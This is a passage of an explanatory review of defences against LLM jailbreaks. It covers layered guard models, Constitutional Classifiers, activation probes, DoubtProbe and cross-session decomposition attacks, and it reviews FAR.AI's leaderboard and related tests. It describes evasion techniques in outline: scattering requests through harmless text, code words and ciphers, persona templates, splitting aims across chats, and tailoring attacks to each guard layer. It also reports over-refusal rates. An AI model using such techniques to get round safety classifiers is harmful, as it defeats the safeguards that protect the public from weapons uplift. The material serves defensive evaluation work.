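| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s |
| Two input guards only | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

The best single defence, WildGuard on the input, achieved 79.9%. One larger combination reached 98.2%, but answer quality fell by 14.3%. The lightest option pairs WildGuard with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier. Prompt Guard stopped every Adaptive and Refusal attack but did nothing against ReNeLLM, which suggests that it detects the wording of known jailbreaks rather than the harm in a request.

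How well a defence worked alone did not predict what it added to a combination. With Self-Reminder alone, SeqBreak's success rate was 96% on Vicuna and 98% on GPT-3.5. But when Luo and Han added Self-Reminder between two input guards and three output guards, SeqBreak's success rate fell from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. ReNeLLM's rose from 1% on both models to 5% on Vicuna and 7% on GPT-3.5.

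The recommended combinations also worked on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in tests with 200 HarmBench requests. The largest combination reduced attack success by an average of 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini, and the pair of input guards reduced it by 90.4% and 84.8%. Three of the five attacks succeeded on no more than 7.5% of requests on GPT-5.4-mini before any defence was added, so the averages for that model depend partly on a small number of requests. On Gemini, only SeqBreak still got past the largest combination, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 16.5%. The two input guards alone lowered that rate to 14%, but ReNeLLM still got past them on 57% of requests.

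The defences also increased over-refusal. Without a defence, neither model refused any of XSTest's safe prompts. With the largest combination, they refused 7.6% and 8.0% of them, compared with 1.2% for the pair of input guards. The pair could be the better choice for a service where most users are harmless.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter stops no additional attacks.

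Templates can push the result towards the worse end of that range. Suppose 90% of attacks are plain and each filter misses 5% of them, while the other 10% use a template that each filter misses 55% of the time. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Even if the filters err independently within each group, the share of attacks that both miss is 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 30.25%, or about 3.3%. An attacker who learns which template works will use it every time, and about 30% of those attacks will get past both filters.

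CASCADE's results can be used to check this on real guards. The next table shows the share of successful attacks that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed as output guards on Vicuna. Each share is the attack's success rate in one run with the guard divided by its success rate without a guard.

| Attack | Llama Guard missed | WildGuard missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
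| Adaptive | 1.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| DSN | 10.1% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Refusal | 1.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| SeqBreak | 68.2% | 30.0% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 26.8% | 22.2% | 5.9% | 6.3% |

DSN closely matches the invented example. About five times as many attacks got past both guards as would have if their misses were independent. On ReNeLLM, their misses were close to independent. On SeqBreak, adding Llama Guard to WildGuard lowered the miss rate only from 30.0% to 26.6%.

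Some of this overlap may come from the judge's errors. If the judge labels a harmless answer as harmful, both guards will rightly let it through, and the answer will appear in the table as a shared miss. Such errors could explain much of the overlap for Adaptive and Refusal, where few attacks got past either guard.

Putting the guards at different stages did not remove the problem. On Vicuna, SeqBreak got past a pair of input guards on 19% of requests and past three output guards on 53%. If the two layers missed requests independently, at most about 10% would get past both. But 19% did, so the output guards stopped none of the requests that the input guards had missed. On GPT-3.5, 15% got past both layers, compared with an expected maximum of about 11%.

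Guard models may share weaknesses because developers train them on similar examples, or because they read the same text. Layers that use different information should share fewer weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the main model's activations, with separate guard models, which read the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a guard's scores than two guards' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a guard stopped more attacks than combining two guards.

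*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which Claude rates each conversation just after replying. The layer flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. However, a template that got the model to answer might also get it to rate the conversation as safe. The 78% also doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed, because it was measured against another classifier.

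### Constitutional Classifiers

CASCADE tested guards that other teams had built. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their own guards specifically to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that names harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and related harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry.

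A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. The team then translates and rewords these examples and puts some into known jailbreaks. Another process generates new attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. The team trains the guards on all this text, along with ordinary harmless requests. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

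The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. At every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score gets too high. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most requests in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to, but it had exploited a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

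The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The human attacks were on the prototype, so the paper does not show that one system both resisted human attackers and kept these increases small.

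Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper system with more context

Further attacks on the first generation showed that attackers could evade it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when asked plainly, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

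The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they added a small classifier that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations that the main model has already computed.

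Training a probe on long exchanges is awkward because each exchange has only one label. If harmful content appears near the end, the harmless opening carries the harmful label too. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's score over 16 tokens, to give z_t at position t, and then weight the training loss at each position by:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

The sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates. If τ is 1 and three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks harmful and does not push the probe to classify the harmless passages as harmful. This helps with mixed contexts, where most of the text may be harmless.

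For each suspicious exchange, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the larger classifier's. People attacked all four versions, with these results:

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
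| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system requires about 1% more computing power.

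The fall in cost is clear, but there were too few serious failures to rank the three newer systems. At the rate for two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious failures, and would produce one or none about half the time by chance. Together, the newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. This combined result is better evidence that the new approach helped, but the comparison is still loose because the systems guarded different Claude models and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

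Anthropic also says in its summary that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%. That is the drop from the 0.38% from 2025 to 0.05%. The first-generation system in this table refused 0.073% of harmless queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

Whether a universal jailbreak is found depends on who is looking for it. No bounty participant found one that got past the two text classifiers and had every question answered in nearly full detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

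### DoubtProbe's check on structure

Constitutional Classifiers need a large training set. DoubtProbe, published by Yin and colleagues in June 2026, instead prompts an existing model to examine each request in two ways.

For the structure check, the model lists the parts of the prompt, rewrites the prompt from that list alone, and compares the result with the original. If an attacker has hidden a request in scattered pieces, the list may leave some of them out, making the rewritten prompt vaguer than the original. DoubtProbe treats that loss as a warning sign, so the model doesn't have to work out what the attacker wants.

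A separate check on meaning reads the original prompt and looks for harmful intent. DoubtProbe blocks the request if either check fails. These are the attack success rates on Qwen2.5-72B:

| Checks in use | DAN persona templates | Prompts revised by a second model | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Structure | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
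| Meaning | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The two checks complement each other on disguised code and revised prompts, but they are weak against persona templates. These templates survive the rewriting intact because they are coherent prose, and the structure check stopped almost none of them.

The 24.9% for persona templates is also lower than the blocking rule could produce. Alone, the structure check removed 0.5 points and the meaning check removed 10.2. A system that blocks when either check fails can remove at most the sum, 10.7 points, which would leave 32.1%. The other 7.2 points must come from variation between runs or a difference in the setup, so the benefit of combining the checks on these templates is uncertain.

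Comparisons with rival defences need similar care. In Yin and colleagues' trial, Llama Guard 3 led to refusals of 83% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions. In the CASCADE study, applying the same guard to the output lowered AlpacaEval scores by only about 4%. The two studies used the guard differently, but such a large gap suggests that Yin and colleagues did not configure it well.

DoubtProbe added 5% to response time, because its checks run while the main model writes its answer. The increase in computation is larger, since every request needs several extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model. The harmless test prompts were plain instructions, some of which looked suspicious. A stricter test would use harmless requests with a complicated structure, such as long programming tasks, which the structure check might also fail to reproduce.

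Yin and colleagues also let three automated attackers revise their prompts against the full defence. The attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 requests. DoubtProbe held up fairly well, but the strongest attacker succeeded far more often than fixed prompts, which averaged 3.3%.

### Requests split across sessions

These guards all examine one prompt or one conversation. An attacker can instead ask harmless-looking questions in separate chats and combine the answers afterwards. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and sent them to eight models. The models answered about 90% of the questions without even partly refusing.

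A defence from August 2026 searches for related earlier questions before it evaluates a new one. An encoder f turns each question into a vector. For a new question q, the system ranks every stored question q_j by the cosine similarity of f(q) and f(q_j) and retrieves the K closest. A guard model then checks whether the new question and the retrieved ones together serve a harmful purpose.

Ordinary search encoders match text by subject, so they often miss questions that share an aim. For example, questions about ticket security features, home printing and resale sites cover different subjects, but together they could help someone sell fake concert tickets. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small encoder to give similar vectors to questions that came from the same aim. With reworded questions, its top ten results contained 64.9% of the related questions, compared with 58.8% for the best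 general encoder, which is over 25 times larger.

The guard caught more harmful cases when its context included more retrieved questions. Qwen3-8B caught 52.1% with one question, 66.1% with three and 74.1% with five. About 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful. A larger guard, Qwen3-14B, caught only 58.5% with five questions because it flagged fewer cases overall.

That 91% would not hold in real traffic, where harmful requests are rare. If half of the test cases were harmful, the figures imply that the guard wrongly flags about 7% of harmless cases. At those rates, if only 100 of 100,000 real requests were harmful, the guard would catch 74 and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly 1% of its flags would be correct. Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to select cases for review, a use that suits it better than automatic blocking.

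In a retrieval test among 50,000 real user questions, the top result served the same aim 95.7% of the time. Adding questions that resembled the target but served other aims lowered the rate to 77.2%, so lookalike questions were a much bigger problem than unrelated traffic. In the hardest version, every encoder did much worse on harmful aims (51% to 62%) than on harmless ones (88% to 96%).

The defence requires a provider to store and search users' past questions, which raises privacy concerns. It also fails if an attacker uses several accounts or providers. Companies have nevertheless started to sell related tools. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on one that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

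### Attacks tailored to the layers

Luo and Han chose attacks by their success on undefended models, so CASCADE does not measure what an attacker could do after studying the guards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tailored attacks to an open, layered pipeline that had stopped standard attacks, and these succeeded on 71% of harmful requests.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, which lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. Developers could reveal less by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request.

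It is harder to decide whether an output guard should see the prompt as well as the answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave theirs only the answer, because wording that fools an input guard might also fool an output guard that sees the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues gave their exchange classifier both, because without the prompt it could not recognise code words. They suggest that a pipeline could include both kinds of output guard, but they did not test the exchange classifier alongside a separate output-only one.

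Developers can also search for tailored attacks themselves. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks for its classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Such automated attackers could be a more demanding test of combined defences than the fixed templates used in most published trials.

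## Tests of deployed models

People usually reach a commercial model through a company's service, which may add filters that users never see. Outside testers can only send requests and read the responses, so they measure the combined effect of all the defences. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading services for their AI Security Leaderboard.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

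The models tested were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI built 1,500 fixed attacks from its 67 known parts. A program put together 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced attacker designed the other 500.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half made the harmful aim obvious. The other half stated no purpose but asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed those requests.

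Each attack was first tested on 8 requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 others. If it again succeeded on at least half, it was tested on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
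| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, although the expert did not tailor the attacks to either model. The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

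The attacks caused nearly all the harmful answers. When FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none.

Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none in any domain.

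FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three, and ran the first round on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol with medium instead of high reasoning. It expects more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have put the two strongest models at a disadvantage.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's main measure is the cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its own tools. The estimates use the random attacks and vary widely with the method:

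| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending divided by the number found | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who drops weak candidates early, by domain | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Attacker who fully tests every candidate, by domain | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

The ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the first row for its claim that both models were jailbroken for under $300. It also claims that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok in every domain. The technical results contradict the second claim, because the $58 figure counts any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

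For the attacker who drops weak candidates early, the estimate is:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (1/u) × d

Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass a first test on 8 requests. Those that pass then take a full test on 103 requests. The share that pass both tests is u, and d corrects for near-duplicates among the successful attacks.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test and 2% pass both. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tests 50 candidates. That is 875 attempts, or about $44 if d is 1. Giving all 50 the full test would cost about $258.

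The correction d is questionable. If the successful attacks are variations on one idea, d rises above 1 and increases the estimated cost. But an attacker who picks candidates at random needs only one that works, and the chance of finding one depends on how many work, not on how similar they are. The correction therefore makes Grok and Gemini look somewhat more expensive to break than they would be for the attacker FAR.AI describes.

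For Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI could only estimate a minimum cost. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost over $14,200. It gives the same minimum for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, although its formula depends on each model's price. The figure is best treated as a rough limit on what the test could detect. It applies only to random search among these parts, and an attacker using a better method might pay much less.

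### Harmful answers the judge missed

A test can find zero universal jailbreaks even if the model gave some harmful answers, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal. The automatic judge also made it harder for a successful attack to count. In a check against 600 human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly reported success for 2.3% of failed ones.

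If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack must actually succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The judge missed a third of successes in biology, so an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the 54 it needed. The lack of universal jailbreaks in biology may therefore partly reflect the judge's errors.

This calculation is rough because the biology figure comes from only 60 successful attacks, and half of the main sample consisted of answers the judge had already marked as successes, so the error rate in the full test could differ. Some attacks did reach 75% in biology on Grok 4.3. The human labels contained no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

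### Which defence did the work

FAR.AI also recorded how often each service rejected a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. These are averages over its two sets of requests:

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
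| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

On Gemini and Grok, biology had the most blocking and was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that the filters helped prevent one, though the judge's errors in biology could have contributed to the result. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the attacks in chemistry, where the service blocked almost no plain requests, so blocking at this stage cannot fully explain its resistance. Its trained refusals or a later filter must have stopped the attacks in chemistry.

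OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, a much weaker result than FAR.AI's test would suggest. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used different requests and counted only attacks that worked at least 75% of the time. If OpenAI's test left out the filter that blocked 88% of plain cyber requests, that may also explain some of the gap.

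Claude's service blocked every plain request before the model could answer, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model itself would have resisted. Anthropic had widened the safety margin of its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, but FAR.AI did not test harmless requests, so the leaderboard cannot show how much legitimate chemistry or security work the classifiers also blocked.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

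The one requirement of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is that no known or easily found attack built from the listed parts should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can choose their own defences, but FAR.AI makes five recommendations for meeting the standard. The leaderboard did not test these recommendations individually, so the evidence for each comes mostly from other research.

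The first recommendation is to monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the final answer is in code. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models make part of the decision to refuse while they reason, so the reasoning is a sensible place to look. Their finding does not establish how many jailbreaks a monitor would catch.

FAR.AI also recommends classifiers that read the model's activations. This recommendation has the best support of the five, because Anthropic's system with an activation probe held up well against human attackers and needed little extra compute.

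Another recommendation is to use independent filters on the input and output that handle encoded text and take account of the whole conversation. Luo and Han's trial supports combining input and output filters, but the filters they tested often missed the same attacks, so running filters separately does not make their errors independent.

Developers should also train models to prioritise system instructions over the user's, so that a user cannot switch off safety rules or assign the model a new role. Edelman and colleagues found that models often follow text that only imitates a trusted role, which shows why this training is necessary. There is less evidence that it stops jailbreak templates.

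The last recommendation is to test combinations of techniques. The roleplay experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues strongly support this, since parts of a template had little effect alone but a large effect in pairs. FAR.AI's own results also support choosing some combinations by hand, because testing random ones greatly underestimated what an experienced attacker could do.

FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard because Anthropic and OpenAI already use defences of this kind. That is reasonable, but a leaderboard with two strong services and two weak ones cannot show which defences account for the difference between them.

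### What a model can still do once jailbroken

FAR.AI's judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, for instance by forcing it to work in a cipher. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on five Claude models by putting multiple-choice science questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and government testers.

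A model's relative loss is the share of its accuracy on plain questions that it loses when the questions are placed inside a jailbreak. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative loss of 25%. The average loss across the jailbreaks and five sets of questions was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the strongest.

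The ability to decode ciphers explains much of the difference. Stronger models could read ciphers that Haiku could not, and models that decoded the question were more likely to answer correctly. Roleplay and other attacks without ciphers greatly reduced Haiku's accuracy but had little effect on the stronger models.

More complex attacks usually did more damage. Zhu and colleagues used the number of tokens an attack added as a rough measure of complexity. Its rank correlation with damage was 0.69, where 1 would mean that attacks adding more tokens always did more damage. The pattern also held within ciphers and within the other attacks.

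The average loss also varied by task, from 12.0% on biology questions that mostly tested recall to 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy by 1 point on the first set and 25 points on the second. The jailbreak may use up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, but the researchers did not test this, and five sets of questions are too few to settle it.

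Multiple-choice tests can hide some of the loss because a model can score 25% by guessing among four options. After correcting for guessing, a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of about 36%, not 25%. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the answers. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing.

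Boundary Point Jailbreaking, one of the attacks in the study, uses automated search to find text that gets past a classifier and leaves the question itself unchanged. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack. On the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier.

That last result comes from only 25 harmful prompts, and it measures whether attacks evaded the classifier, not whether the model gave harmful help. If the model refused, the classifier would have nothing to block and the exchange would still count as evasion. Even so, the result shows how much FAR.AI's test left out by excluding attacks that adapt to the target. FAR.AI found these too expensive to run at scale, but noted that they can work especially well against the strongest defences.

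### Why success rate alone misstates harm

A model with a lower attack success rate can still give more harmful help. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests to each of two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 80 | 50 |
| Share of those answers that are correct | 40% | 90% |
| Correct harmful answers | 32 | 45 |

The stronger model refuses more often but gives the attacker 13 more correct answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

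The number of correct answers is also an incomplete measure, because some answers matter far more than others. A jailbreak that anyone can copy is more dangerous than one that takes an expert a week. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that reflects some of this. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework when it made Claude Fable 5 available again.

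### Newer models and other tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a company that tests AI models updates as new ones come out, covers several models released after FAR.AI's test. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Lower figures are better:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
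| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not fully independent, so an attacker would probably need more. A single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so these rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's results.

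Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which one they face. In the November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how long attackers need. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every leading model they tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. These figures are a year old, but they show that developers can make jailbreaks take much longer without eliminating them.

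Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Together with the results from Zhu and colleagues, this is worrying because a more capable model is not reliably harder to jailbreak and keeps more of its ability when jailbroken.

An additional problem with downloadable weights is that users can run the models without the developer's filters. Davies found these models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In separate tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI found that simple attacks defeated almost all of the models' safeguards (*Security Stress Test*, 2026; Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

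Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) presents another index, which includes the harmless requests that FAR.AI's method lacks. It pairs them with harmful requests about the same type of harm. Its score combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the compliance rate on the harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without added filters, because an attacker would probably use them that way. A difference in score between an open and a closed model may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training.

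In a separate ranking from August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as FAR.AI did. F5 has a commercial interest in security problems, but the agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's result came only from its choice of attacks.

### Safeguards that change and details that stay private

A published score applies to the service as it was when tested. The developer can add a filter, move a threshold or block a specific attack the next day without changing the model's name. FAR.AI gave the companies a full version of its report before publication so that they could fix the flaws it had found. Anyone who repeats the test now and gets a different result cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the service has changed.

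FAR.AI's earlier work with a developer can also affect the comparison. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes how it bypassed all the real-time safeguards OpenAI had planned for a new model in 2025, and how OpenAI fixed them before release. A developer that has already fixed weaknesses FAR.AI found may do better against that team's attacks without being equally well protected against other attacks.

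Testers have good reason to keep successful attacks private, but outsiders can then check only the arithmetic, not whether the attacks were fair or the answers harmful. FAR.AI shares its full report only with governments, developers and established researchers, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

Reporting a jailbreak does not guarantee a fix either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for changes. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so this is the tester's account. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

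### The demand to block every jailbreak

In June 2026, the White House demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks, which led to a dispute with outside experts. No published test suggests that any developer could do this. The UK testers broke every model they tried, and even Claude Fable 5's clean result in July covered only fixed attacks made from known parts. A limit on how easily an attacker can find a universal jailbreak would at least be measurable. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

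Anthropic has since set itself a stricter condition than FAR.AI's minimum. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
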